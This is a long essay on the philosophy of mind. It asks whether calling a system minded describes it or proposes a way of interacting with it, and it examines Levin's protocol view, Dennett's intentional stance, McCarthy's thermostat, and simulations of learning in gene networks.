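# Is calling something a mind a claim about it, or a way of dealing with it?

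## The question and the terms it needs

People use mental words for more than other people. A dog "knows" the way home, and a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees. Philosophers often use the thermostat as an example because its workings are so simple. It turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too warm, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. Everyone agrees on how it works, but they disagree about the sentence that says it "wants" something. Perhaps the sentence is true, because something about the device amounts to wanting. Perhaps it is false, because only creatures with brains or feelings want anything. Or perhaps truth is the wrong test, and people say it because it helps them predict quickly when the boiler will come on.

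Some scientists and philosophers take a version of that last option. On the *protocol view*, to say that a system wants or believes something is to propose a way of dealing with it, a set of tools and expectations to try out, rather than to state what it is. The biologist Michael Levin takes this view of cells, machines and animals alike in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*. The main precedent is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

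### Three beliefs and a stuck valve

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979), the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gave an early defence of attributing beliefs and goals to a thermostat. He credited it with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He held that it has no opinion on whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

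McCarthy also distinguished between legitimate and useful ascriptions. An ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine, predict its behaviour or repair it. He held that ascribing beliefs to the thermostat is legitimate, but conceded that nobody needs to do so to understand such a simple device. He made the argument partly to provoke, and it did provoke the philosopher John Searle, who called it his favourite in "the literature of exaggerated claims on behalf of the digital computer", in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024).

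Ascribing beliefs to thermostats was useful to McCarthy as well as provocative. When part of his house grew too hot, he asked whether one thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were too cold, or whether another mistakenly believed that the water was. Neither was mistaken, because the fault was a stuck valve, but thinking in terms of beliefs had given him a short list of possible faults before anyone opened a device. He added that the beliefs vary less than the mechanisms across all possible thermostats, since there are many ways to build a device that measures temperature.

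That remark is relevant to a condition that the philosopher Jonathan Bennett sets out in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Bennett holds that a mental explanation adds something when it unifies a range of behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal, for example, seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and "it wants food" picks out what these have in common. A single thermostat does badly by this standard because one switch accounts for everything it does, though thermostats as a class do rather better. But this is only a condition for when a mental description is worth using, so people can accept it whether they think the description is literally true or just convenient.

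### Content and experience

To say that a system believes, wants, knows or feels something is to make an *attribution*. Most of the disputed attributions concern states with content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usage, a person believes something whenever she takes it to be the case, whether or not she is thinking about it at the time. The content of a desire is whatever would satisfy it. A belief and a desire can have the same content, as when one person believes that the room is at 20 degrees and another wants it to be. If the room is at 17, the belief is mistaken, but the desire is only unsatisfied. Predicting what someone will do requires knowing both what she believes and what she wants. A person who wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 17 will probably turn up the heating.

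Philosophers call this property of being about something *intentionality*. The word is misleading because it suggests doing something on purpose. The cognitive scientists Thellman and Ziemke (2019) point out in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* that intentions are only one kind of intentional state, alongside beliefs, hopes, fears and hunches. They also note that theorists disagree about what sort of property intentionality is. Searle treats it as biological, and McCarthy and Dennett do not, which largely explains why Searle found the thermostat funny.

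A system has *experience*, or phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that system. Warmth feels like something to a person in a heated room, and one can ask whether it feels like anything to the thermostat. Whether a system has experience is a separate question from whether it has cognition.

- Cognition with little or no experience of it: a practised driver handles the car automatically while thinking about something else. Antikythera's *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)* counts driving of this kind as implicit cognition, which goes on outside conscious awareness.
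- Experience with little or no content: a person can feel anxious about nothing in particular. Thellman and Ziemke class undirected anxiety, along with pain, among phenomenal states, and set these apart from states that carry content.

Both examples can be disputed. The driver may experience the road and immediately forget it, and some philosophers hold that even free-floating anxiety presents the world as threatening. Still, evidence that a system solves problems is not automatically evidence that it feels anything. According to Closer To Truth's *Levin’s Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a summary Levin verified in July 2026, he claims that cognition extends at least as far down as chemical networks and that consciousness "likely" does as well.

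### What could make an attribution true

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, contrasts realism and interpretationism about belief. For a realist, asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether she has a certain virus. There is a fact inside her, and outsiders make better or worse guesses at it. For an interpretationist, it is more like asking whether she has style or talent, where a sensible reply begins with "it depends what you're interested in". Dennett thought it was a mistake to assume that a theorist must choose between the two views. On his account, belief is perfectly objective, but an observer can discern it only by adopting a certain predictive strategy. Much of the later argument about Dennett is over whether he can consistently hold both claims.

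The wider field has at least six positions.

| Position | What it makes of "The thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees" |
|---|---|
| Realism | True or false because of facts that do not depend on anyone's interpretation |
| Instrumentalism | A tool for predicting the boiler, which need not describe anything real |
| Interpretationism | True if a good interpretation of the device's behaviour includes the want |
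| Behaviourism | Shorthand for what the device does and would do as the temperature changes |
| Functionalism | True if some state of the device plays the causal role of a want, whatever the device consists of |
| Eliminativism | False, and false of people too, because nothing has wants and a mature science will drop the word |

These six positions can overlap. A functionalist is usually also a realist, since whether a device's state plays a given role is a fact about the device. Realists also disagree about which facts matter. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), judges that representationalism is probably the dominant model of belief in recent academic philosophy. Representationalists hold, roughly, that a believer has an inner representation with the right content. Schwitzgebel prefers dispositionalism, on which to believe something is to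 be disposed to act and react in the ways that fit it. A thermostat has a part whose state varies with the temperature, and a representationalist might consider whether that state is a representation of the right kind. A dispositionalist may well deny that the thermostat has beliefs because it has so few dispositions.

The protocol view is closest to instrumentalism. An instrumentalist wants an attribution of mind to predict successfully, but Levin also wants it to guide how to change the system, for example by rewiring or training it. Protocol theorists differ from eliminativists because they want to keep the mental words and use them in places where most people would not think of using them.

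### Four questions about robots

Thellman and Ziemke complain that research on robots keeps running four questions together:

- Do robots have minds? (the reality question)
- Do people think that robots have minds? (the belief question)
- What kinds of mental states do people ascribe to robots? (the attribution question)
- Does ascribing those states help people predict what a robot will do? (the intentional stance question)

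People can attribute mental states to something without believing that it has a mind. Viewers who watch Donald Duck chase two chipmunks for stealing his popcorn follow the scene by attributing anger to him, but none of them thinks that a drawing has a mind. Asking people directly whether something has a mind can therefore mislead a researcher. Thellman and Ziemke cite work in which people described a robot's behaviour in mental terms but denied that it had a mind when asked directly. In another study, respondents could say either that a robot "knew" where a box was or that it had "identified the location", and they preferred the wording without the mental term.

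A common attribution doesn't have to be useful, either. Someone may predict that the thermostat will heat the house in the morning because it wants a certain temperature and knows that the room cooled overnight. The prediction is right, but no better than one from a plain description of the switch. Dennett argued that, in practice, nobody can predict a chess computer's moves without attributing wants and knowledge to it. As of 2019, researchers had largely not measured where robots fall between these two cases.

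Thellman and Ziemke recommend measuring it with the false-belief task, which psychologists developed for studying children. A participant sees an agent observe an object in one place. The agent leaves, the object is moved, and the participant has to say where the agent will look for it. The agent's belief has to be false because, if it were true, the participant could answer correctly from the object's location without considering what the agent believes.

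Thellman and Ziemke treat whether it is useful to attribute a mind to something and whether that mind is real as independent questions, because a prediction depends on how the observer conceives of the behaviour. They see no reason why the truth of that conception should affect the prediction. To answer them, a protocol theorist has to argue either that usefulness settles the reality question or that the reality question has no answer of its own. Successful predictions are not enough by themselves, since attributing mental states also works well enough for a cartoon duck.

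### The missing definition

Science cannot yet answer the reality question by checking which systems have cognition, because it has not established what cognition is. Cognitive scientists broadly agree on their component disciplines and on their topics, which include perception, memory, learning and language. But as Akagi (2017) explains in *Rethinking the Problem of Cognition*, they do not agree on what makes these things cognitive. Since the 1980s the disagreement has spread to whether plants and microbes have cognition, and whether a tool or a notebook can be part of someone's cognitive processes. Akagi quotes exasperated verdicts from other philosophers, including "embarrassing" and "scandalous".

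Many researchers have looked for a *mark of the cognitive*, a set of conditions that every case of cognition meets and nothing else does. They want to use it to decide which systems count as cognitive, which of the competing research traditions deserve pursuit, and which disciplines belong to the field. The answer also matters for funding, because a grant to study plant cognition is wasted if plants have no cognition.

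The philosopher Marco Facchin (2023), in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, argues that nobody can currently supply such a mark. One possible aim is to capture the everyday notion, but there probably isn't a single one. In a Swiss survey he cites, 44 percent of respondents thought robots were genuinely intelligent and 56 percent did not. The project also conflicts with psychologists' leading theories of concepts, on which people sort things by overall resemblance to typical or remembered cases and no single feature is necessary.

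If the aim is instead to define a scientific category, the difficulty is that research traditions contradict one another. Some theorists take cognition to be independent of the environment in an important sense, and others take it to depend on the environment essentially. Joining the rival definitions with "or" would include every view without settling the disagreement. Facchin doubts that evidence can settle it, because the parties dispute what counts as evidence. Both sides in the dispute over mental representation, for instance, accept that inner states track outer things and help to explain behaviour. They disagree about whether to call those states representations, and examining the brain does not resolve this. Arguments have not eliminated traditions either. Minsky and Papert published a rigorous critique of early neural networks in 1969, but neural network research continued.

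His case depends on a demanding standard, as he admits. Many of his objections don't apply to a looser account, on which cognition is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together. But that account leaves borderline cases undecided, and those are the ones people wanted the mark to decide.

A pragmatic answer is appealing here because a laboratory can test whether training changes how a cell responds without first deciding whether the cell is cognitive. McCarthy had already proposed something similar when he chose to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, instead of combining them into a concept of mind and asking whether a machine has a mind.

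But the missing definition does not prove the protocol view. Facchin considers a similar worry, that without a mark cognitive science slides into operationalism, the doctrine that the meaning of a theoretical term consists in measurement results. He rejects it because operationalism is a theory of what words mean, and being unable to define a word does not imply any such theory. The same reply applies to the claim that "the cell remembers" means only that a certain way of handling the cell is worth trying. That claim is also a theory of meaning, and it needs its own argument.

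Facchin leaves open whether cognition has a mark. His argument is compatible with a sharp boundary that nobody can yet locate and with a boundary that is itself vague. Vagueness would not help the protocol theorist much, because a vague word like "bald" still describes heads. Akagi manages without a definition by mapping the disagreement among experts and leaving the contested cases marked as contested. Biologists also work without an agreed definition of life, and few of them would infer that calling a bacterium alive merely proposes a way to handle it.

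## Levin's claim that cognitive terms name ways of interacting

Levin says something like this about mental words, but he arrives at it through a dispute over whether organisms are machines. Some biologists hold that they are and others deny it. Levin thinks both camps wrongly assume that there is one accurate picture of what a living thing is. In his 2025 essay for the magazine Noema, he proposes that every cognitive, computational or mechanical term is "a statement of a proposed protocol for effectively interacting with the system". Calling a clock a mechanism suggests an *interaction protocol* that involves opening the back, while calling a dog a learner suggests training it with rewards such as biscuits.

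The essay begins with advice not to hire an orthopaedic surgeon who doubts that the body works as a machine, or a psychotherapist who thinks that it does. A heating engineer should believe that thermostats have "nano-goals". Each of them needs a different view of how much mind or mechanism is present, even when the surgeon and the therapist treat the same patient.

This example proves less than Levin wants it to. The surgeon and the therapist work on different features of the patient, and both of their descriptions could be true. The surgeon's chisel works because bone is rigid, whatever anyone proposes. So the example supports pluralism, the view that no single description of a person is complete, but it doesn't settle whether each description states a fact.

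Levin says people may propose any "bag of tools" they like, such as rewiring, training or psychoanalysis, but must then test how well it works. Experiments should therefore decide how a specialist in regenerative medicine regards a patient's cells. Levin thinks the results so far favour paying attention to the minds of cells.

### The scale of persuadability

*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) had already set out a way to compare protocols. Levin places systems on a scale of *persuadability*, according to which kind of intervention changes their behaviour most efficiently. He presents the scale as a variant of Dennett's intentional stance that makes the engineering more explicit. He uses four examples to mark points along it.

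| System | What changes its behaviour | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Rewiring or replacing parts | A great deal about how it works |
| Thermostat | Resetting its target | How to read and change the target, but not how the device reaches it |
| Animal | Signals, rewards, punishments and training | What to reward it with, but not how it stores what it learns |
| Human being | A rational argument | What the person will accept as a reason, but nothing about her neurons |

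Levin spells out the required knowledge for the first three, and the last entry extends the pattern. The more of the work the system does itself, the less the user needs to know about its insides. Levin's example is a pigeon that has to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. In principle, someone could connect equipment to its neurons, read the visual input and drive other neurons to make the bird walk to the correct button. He doubts anyone will manage this in our lifetimes, but people can train the pigeon, just as they trained animals for thousands of years without knowing how brains work.

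An experimenter places a system on the scale by comparing how much prediction and control each method gives with how much effort and knowledge it takes. Someone who places a system too high, for example by attributing hopes and dreams to a thermostat, predicts it no better than before. Levin declines to say that a thermos knows whether to keep a drink hot or cold, because no theory of thermos cognition improves on basic thermodynamics. Someone who places a system too low gives up an easy means of control and has to manage every part separately.

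Levin thinks scientists worry too much about overestimating a system's cognitive abilities and too little about underestimating them. He blames Morgan's Canon, the rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental capacity when a lower one will do. If biologists assume that a tissue cannot learn, they will not look for treatments that work by training it.

The 2022 test covers only what the user does to the system. In the 2025 essay, Levin also wants researchers to find out how to "perhaps be changed by" a system, and his list of techniques ranges from rewiring to love. With more capable systems, the influence can run both ways. Someone who tries to persuade a colleague by argument has to listen to the replies and may end up persuaded herself, which cannot happen when she repairs a clock. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier test, because if a conversation changes her aim, it makes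 little sense to score the conversation by how well it served the original one.

### The thermostat in numbers

Suppose someone wants their bedroom at 17 degrees at night instead of 20. The figures below are invented, and the hours include learning what to do and doing it.

| Method | Nights in 100 at 17 degrees | Hours of effort | Nights per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewire the circuit | 95 | 5 | 19 |
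| Turn the dial | 95 | 0.1 | 950 |
| Reward the device for cool nights | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Explain the price of gas to it | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Turning the dial is 50 times as efficient as rewiring, so the thermostat belongs with the systems that have a target that can be reset. Saying "It wants the room at 20 degrees" is useful because it prompts the householder to look for a way to change that target. "It doesn't care about the gas bill" is true enough, but it doesn't give the householder anything to try.

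The ranking depends on the task. If McCarthy's valve sticks again, turning the dial achieves nothing and a plumber with a spanner does better, although the thermostat has not changed. The ranking also depends on the user. A heating engineer who could rewire the circuit in half an hour would score 190 nights per hour with that method instead of 19. And someone has to decide to count an hour of study the same as an hour of work.

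Levin accepts that estimates of a system's agency are relative to an observer and open to revision. But once the householder has chosen a task and a way of counting effort, she can't also choose the score. The dial works because of how the device is built, and a realist will want to say that the attribution was about this fact.

### Training a gene network

A gene regulatory network is a set of genes that raise and lower one another's activity. How best to interact with one is less obvious than with a thermostat. Researchers who want to change a network's behavior usually plan to alter its structure, for instance by adding or removing a gene. In *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022) investigated whether they could produce a lasting change using only stimuli, as an animal trainer does.

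They used computer simulations, not living cells, to test 35 published models of gene, protein and metabolic networks. Each model is a set of differential equations for how fast the level of each molecule changes. In each network, they tried every way of assigning three molecules the roles of food, bell and salivation in Pavlov's experiment.

Before training, stimulating the "food" molecule had to change the response, and stimulating the "bell" molecule had to leave it unchanged. A response counted as changed if its average level doubled or halved. The researchers stimulated a molecule by holding it at 100 times its normal maximum or a hundredth of its normal minimum. For training, they stimulated "food" and "bell" together. They then tested "bell" by itself, and if the response now changed, they counted this as an associative memory.

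They also tested for four other kinds of memory. The simplest was a response that stayed changed after the "food" stimulus ended. They found some kind of memory in all but four of the networks, and three of those four had fewer than four molecules. Most kinds were more common in the biological networks than in 500 random networks with similar structural properties. But when the researchers trained a second association after the first, every network lost both.

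The word "learning" adds no prediction to the chemistry here, since the researchers found every memory by solving the equations. But it helps them choose which experiments to run. A list of reaction rates gives no obvious reason to stimulate two molecules together and then test one alone. The word also meets Bennett's condition for a useful mental explanation, because it groups networks that have different chemistry but respond to the same training.

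It may also suggest treatments. Biswas and colleagues modelled drug resistance as habituation, the weakening of a response under repeated stimulation, and found habituation in 27 of the networks. In 17 of those, they could remove at least some of it by stimulating another molecule, without changing the wiring. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* describes later simulations in which further stimuli erased a network's memories, again without changing its connections.

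A sceptic could reply that engineers already have words for this. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that feedback loops may explain the simple memories, and compare them to a latch. A latch is an electronic circuit that holds its state after the input ends, and few people would say that it has learned anything.

The associative memories are more impressive, but they need careful controls. If stimulating "food" alone would have made "bell" effective, then the pairing made no difference. Biswas and colleagues also found such cases, which they call transfer memory. A similar doubt applies to an experiment on a living cell that *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* discusses. Researchers used electric shocks to train a paramecium to avoid a vibration, but did not rule out effects that resemble conditioning without any association.

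Calling what a network does "learning" can also raise expectations that the network does not meet. A dog can learn that a bell, a whistle or the fridge door means food. The chemical networks in *Evolution of Associative Learning in Chemical Networks* could associate only two stimuli that their genes had specified in advance. This matters by Levin's standard, because a protocol includes expectations as well as tools. The simulations give some support to treating gene networks as trainable, but Biswas and colleagues point out that a network may behave differently inside a cell than in isolation.

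### Three readings

The claim that cognitive terms propose protocols could mean at least three things. Take "the cell remembers the drug":

- **The meaning reading:** the sentence means only that the speaker proposes a certain protocol, such as timing the doses as one would time the trials in a training experiment.
- **The evidence reading:** the success of the protocol is the only evidence that the cell remembers, but the sentence can still describe the cell.
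- **The no-further-fact reading:** once everyone knows which protocols succeed, there is nothing more to find out about whether the cell has a memory or a mind.

These three readings are easy to confuse. Astronomers know the temperature of a distant star only from its light, but "the star is hot" describes the star rather than its light, and the star would be hot even if nobody looked. Someone can likewise accept the evidence reading about minds and reject the other two.

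Levin comes closest to making a claim about what cognitive terms mean in the sentence about protocols, and again when he explains what people are "really saying" when they call something a machine or intelligent. As a theory of what the words mean, this has trouble with ordinary cases. For example, a historian who says that Napoleon wanted to conquer Russia is not proposing a way to interact with him.

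Conditionals are another problem. A doctor might say, "If the cell remembers the drug, the next dose will do less." She has not said that the cell remembers, so she has not proposed treating it as something that does. But "remembers" must mean the same in her conditional as in the plain statement "The cell remembers the drug," or she could not later discover that the cell remembers and conclude that the next dose will do less. The philosopher Peter Geach raised this objection against theories that treat moral words as expressing attitudes. A protocol theorist could answer that the sentence is about which protocols would work if someone tried them. That is a much better theory, but it makes the sentence a true or false statement about the cell's dispositions, which is roughly what Schwitzgebel thinks a belief attribution is.

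Much of what Levin writes about experiments fits the evidence reading. He says that no system displays its capabilities openly and that experimenters have to discover them. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin extend the problem of other minds, the question of how anyone can know that another person has a mind, to every system. They describe the possible cognitive states of unfamiliar agents as "epistemically latent", which suggests that there may be something for observers to miss. But they conclude from this that cognitive assessments are claims about which protocols are effective. That doesn't follow. A statement about a star's temperature is about the star, even though astronomers use telescopes to measure it.

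Levin gives the most explicit support for the no-further-fact reading. In 2022, he described properties such as cognition as "defined by how much benefit their recognition offers to science". He also denied any absolute difference between saying that a system knows something and saying that it "knows" it, holding that the only difference is how useful a model containing that term will be. The 2025 essay includes the slogan "nothing is anything", but Levin mostly argues there against the assumption that there is only one correct picture. He also writes that "many things can be true at once". If several descriptions of a cell are true, there are more facts about it than the mechanists thought.

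Levin argues mainly from borderline cases that we should give up the search for a single answer. An embryo develops smoothly from a single cell into a person, with no obvious moment when it acquires a mind. Engineers can combine living tissue and circuitry, potentially in any proportion. Levin therefore asks how many living cells a robot needs before its cognition becomes genuine, and concludes that there is no dividing line. He may well be right, but cognition could still be real without one, just as baldness is real although no exact number of hairs marks where it begins.

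### What Levin takes literally

Levin often writes as though cells really have goals. He says he has staked his laboratory career on the existence of goals, preferences and memories in cells and tissues. He wants scientists to drop the scare quotes around mental words, and he compares this to Newton's use of one word for the force that pulls on both falling objects and the moon.

Dropping the quotation marks is consistent with the protocol view. If all mental terms propose protocols, a person "knows" things in the same sense as a cell does, and scare quotes would mark a contrast that doesn't exist. Human knowledge then becomes a matter of protocols too. The comparison with Newton, however, counts against this view. He could use one word because the same force acts on the apple and the moon, whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so.

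Levin says that training animals works "because we correctly identified them as learning agents". He also says that attributing a mind can improve prediction "by recognizing the true features of the systems with which we interact". In both cases he explains the protocol's success by the truth of the attribution. On the no-further-fact reading, this explains nothing, because being a learning agent just *is* being something that training works on.

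Bongard and Levin (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, face a similar difficulty with computers. They hold that anything is a computer, in a given context, to the degree that treating it as one helps an observer predict and control it better than rival metaphors do. On this view, the same material can perform several computations at once for different observers, which they call polycomputing. A spider's web, for example, both catches prey and senses sound.

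This seems to imply that an organism computes nothing when nobody is observing it. Bongard and Levin deny this, because an organism's parts observe one another. A cell that responds to a neighbour's signals interprets them in its own way, even with no scientist present. So computation doesn't depend on *human* observers, which is a step towards realism.

It also raises the question of what makes a cell an observer. If "observer" also names an interaction protocol, then the cell is an observer only relative to some further observer, and the same question arises about that one. If the cell is an observer independently of any other observer, then at least one term in the theory describes what a system is.

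**Search efficiency.** Chis-Ciure and Levin's measure of intelligence looks more realist still. They define a problem space by the states a system can be in, the moves it can make, the moves that are impossible, a way of evaluating states, and how far ahead the system looks. They then compare how much the system spends to reach its goal with how much a random searcher would spend:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

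Here τ_blind is the expected cost of a random walk to the goal, and τ_agent is the expected cost for the system itself. The random searcher obeys the same constraints and has the same cost per move. Suppose a thermostat uses 2 kilowatt-hours to bring the room to 20 degrees, and a device that switches the heat at random uses 20 on average. The ratio is 10, so K is 1. A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and each additional point means a tenfold reduction in expected cost. The scores of independent stages add up, so a stage that reduces the cost by a factor of 10 followed by one that reduces it by a factor of 100 gives a K of 3.

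Chis-Ciure and Levin apply the measure to models of two organisms. One is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that moves towards the source of a chemical signal. They divide its surface into about 500 patches. In the model, it moves by pushing out bulges of about 3 micrometres roughly every 15 seconds, and it can't make moves that would tear its membrane. The other is a flatworm that regenerates its head after exposure to barium. On assumptions they consider conservative, they estimate an advantage over random search ranging from about 200-fold (K = 2.3) to 10²¹-fold (K = 21).

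Enormous values like the second are easy to get by counting possibilities. If a problem's only solution is one particular setting of 70 on-off switches, blind search would take about 10²¹ attempts on average, so a system that found the setting at the first attempt would have a K of 21. If the analyst decided that only 50 of the switches were relevant, the same performance would give a K of 15. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is only as good as the random baseline.

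Once someone has specified the problem space, including the goal, K has a definite value that does not depend on what anyone finds useful to say. A stone rolling downhill reaches the valley floor far more efficiently than a random walker does, so it scores well if we count the valley floor as its goal. Adding obstacles helps to distinguish the stone from an amoeba, because the stone stops at the first wall while the amoeba may find a way round. But calculating K still requires assuming a goal, so the result cannot show that the system has one.

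Chis-Ciure and Levin give two accounts of where the goal comes from. They describe the problem spaces that biological agents navigate as "observer-defined", but they say that the evaluation of states reflects the system's "intrinsic goals". If the observer supplies the goal, K measures how well the system does something the observer cares about. If the goal is intrinsic, K depends on a realist claim about the system. They also concede that K is not cognition in their critics' demanding sense.

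Levin now also speaks of minds as patterns from a non-physical space, like the realm where Platonists locate mathematical truths. His Noema essay contains a milder version of this idea, describing cognition as "facilitated but not circumscribed by the embodiment on which it supervenes", meaning that a body makes a mind possible without fully determining it. If he means the Platonic proposal literally, he is saying what minds are and where they come from, so he can't also hold that there is nothing to know about them beyond which protocols work.

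Levin could instead treat the proposal as one more metaphor, and keep or discard it depending on the experiments it leads to. He would then need to explain which experiments go better for a researcher who believes in the non-physical space than for one who has only noticed that simple systems can do surprising things.

The most coherent version of Levin's view includes the evidence reading and pluralism, and treats the capacities that experiments reveal as real. This view is defensible, but it requires dropping the claim that cognitive terms never describe what a system is.

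### Organisms and machines

Another criticism is that Levin's approach erases the difference between organisms and machines. The biologist Jaeger (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, argues that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so. His case relies on *autopoiesis*, the way living things continually produce and maintain themselves. An organism has goals of its own because it must keep itself going, whereas a programmer gives an algorithm its goals. An organism also has to work out for itself what is relevant in what Jaeger calls a large world, while an algorithm works in a small world, where someone has already defined the problem.

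The worry about Levin's account is that persuadability leaves all this out. A cell that regulates its salt level and a thermostat that regulates a room's temperature could sit at the same point on the scale if the best way to influence either is to reset its target. But the cell may die if it stops regulating, and the thermostat doesn't depend on regulating the room to continue existing.

Levin replies that he is not reducing organisms to machines, because he thinks the usual idea of a machine doesn't fully describe machines either. He thinks even simple algorithms have unexpected abilities. He also complains that people who insist living things are not machines rarely say which machines they mean. If they mean the ones that exist today, he largely agrees, though he expects such claims to go out of date quickly. He sees no reason why evolution, a process of trial and error, should be the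 only way to produce a mind.

These are good replies to someone who thinks a mind requires the right material or ancestry, but Jaeger's criterion is about organisation. A critic who uses it could accept that an engineered system that produced and maintained itself would be an agent and still deny that a thermostat is one. Hybrids may show that self-production comes in degrees, but that doesn't refute the criterion, because a difference of degree can still be important.

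Levin could better answer that if self-production matters, it should affect which protocols work. Someone can rely on a cell to repair itself, or influence it by withholding food, and neither method works on a thermostat. Capturing such differences requires more than a single scale from clocks to people, and Levin does say that the degree of cognition is shorthand for a range of capacities that vary in several ways. Jaeger would presumably object that the protocols work differently *because* one system maintains itself and the other doesn't. He could then accept all of Levin's experimental results and still say that Levin has mistaken an effect of the difference for the difference itself.

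### Literal and borrowed words

The remaining objection is that biologists don't use mental words literally when they apply them to cells. Chis-Ciure and Levin discuss a version from the philosopher Fred Adams, who accuses researchers of equivocating on words like "learning" and "memory". On his account, genuine cognition involves representations that are about something, can be wrong, and present their object under one aspect and not another. For example, a person can believe that a room is at 20 degrees Celsius without believing that it is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, although these are the same temperature.

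Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that tissues have basic forms of all this. In flatworms, a stable electrical pattern across the cells determines how many heads the animal will grow if it is injured. Experimenters can change the pattern, and the number it sets can differ from the number of heads the animal has now. So the pattern seems to represent a possible future body, not the present one. They add that tissues can misread such patterns and develop abnormally as a result, which they count as error.

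This is a serious reply on the first two conditions but a weaker one on the third. Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that the patterns are arbitrary signs that work only because cells interpret them in a shared way. But a red traffic light is also an arbitrary sign, and its being arbitrary doesn't make it express one way of thinking about stopping rather than another.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects to what she calls the "freewheeling" attribution of functions across species. She argues that cognitive functions evolved together with the structures that carry them out, so biologists can't assign one lineage's function to another just because the behaviour looks similar. Chis-Ciure and Levin respond that researchers must justify each use of a cognitive term by the discoveries and new abilities it leads to. This limits the attributions but doesn't answer her objection, because a term could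 lead to many discoveries about flatworms and still refer to something different in them than in people.

The evidence is also disputed. Loy and colleagues (2021) reviewed experiments on associative learning in single-celled organisms and found clear limitations and at least some results that did not replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin cite this review, accept that such experiments are difficult, and welcome the correction, but they remain optimistic because of the wider body of results.

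In the Noema essay, Levin says that all scientific terms are metaphors and that some are better than others, so cognitive terms for cells are no worse in principle than "molecular pathway". This would dispose of the complaint that "the cell remembers" is *merely* metaphorical, but it would also undercut the flatworm argument. That argument is meant to show that a tissue meets the ordinary standard for having a representation, and if every term is a metaphor, there is no literal standard to meet.

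## Dennett's intentional stance

Levin presents his scale as a variant of an idea that Dennett had been developing since his 1971 paper "Intentional Systems". Dennett asks a narrower question than Levin, namely how people predict what a thing will do. He argues that when one particular method of prediction works well enough, the thing really does have beliefs.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

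In *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, beim Graben (2018) recounts the example of a chess computer from Dennett's 1971 paper. Suppose the computer's opponent has just attacked its queen. Someone who wants to predict the computer's reply can choose between three strategies.

| Strategy | What the predictor needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Physical stance | The state of every circuit, the incoming signals and the laws of physics | Never in principle, but in practice there are far too many variables |
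| Design stance | The program, or a good idea of what it does | When the machine breaks down |
| Intentional stance | The position on the board, the rules, and the assumption that the computer plays sensibly to win | When the machine breaks down or the program plays badly |

Each stance further down the table takes less work to use but adds an assumption. With the design stance, we assume that the machine works as its designers intended, and with the intentional stance, we also assume that they designed it to choose good moves. Dennett illustrates the limits of the design stance with an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if someone fills it with liquid helium, we need physics to predict what it will do.

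The stances can also lead to different predictions about the same move. Suppose the program looks four moves ahead and the opponent has set a trap that closes on the fifth. Someone who knows the program can predict that the computer will fall for the trap, while someone using the intentional stance will wrongly expect the computer to avoid it.

Most opponents of a chess computer use the intentional stance, because nobody can work through the program by hand during a game. The stance rarely identifies a single move, but Dennett points out that perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves are sensible. If 36 moves are legal and the computer will choose one of the six sensible ones, a guess among those six has a 1 in 6 chance of being right, instead of 1 in 36.

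### How to attribute beliefs and desires

In "True Believers", Dennett sets out the intentional strategy in four steps:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. As a rule, these are the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests.
3. Work out what it ought to want. For people, the basic list is survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, together with whatever they believe is the best means to these.
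4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

The "ought" here concerns what would be rational, not what would be morally right. For example, a woman catches the 8.10 bus to work every weekday. One morning the bus company cancels it, but announces this only on a website she never reads. She has seen the bus leave at 8.10 for years, so she ought to believe it will leave at 8.10 today. She can see rain through the window, so she ought to believe it is raining. She could count the tiles on the roof opposite, but their number doesn't interest her, so we have no reason to attribute a belief about it to her. She ought to want to keep her job and stay dry. We therefore predict that just before 8.10 she will be waiting at the stop under an umbrella, even though the bus has been cancelled.

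The second step covers only truths, but her belief about the bus is false. Dennett allows for this by requiring a special history for any false belief, and he thinks that history will consist mostly of true beliefs. Hers comes from true beliefs about all the previous mornings. Odd desires need a special history too, and very specific ones usually need language. Nobody could work out from a diner's situation that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette with half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy, but he can say so. Dennett warns that words can also make a desire look more exact than it was, as when a customer orders some baked beans and the waiter asks how many.

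The predictor starts with a very strong assumption of rationality, that the agent believes everything that follows from her beliefs and never contradicts herself, and then weakens the assumption as necessary. Dennett says little in "True Believers" about how to weaken it, and his critics concentrate on this gap.

### More than pretending

In 1971 Dennett dismissed doubts about whether a chess computer *really* has beliefs. He had defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it, which does not require the system to have any. The definition is therefore compatible with the view that attributing them is merely a useful pretence.

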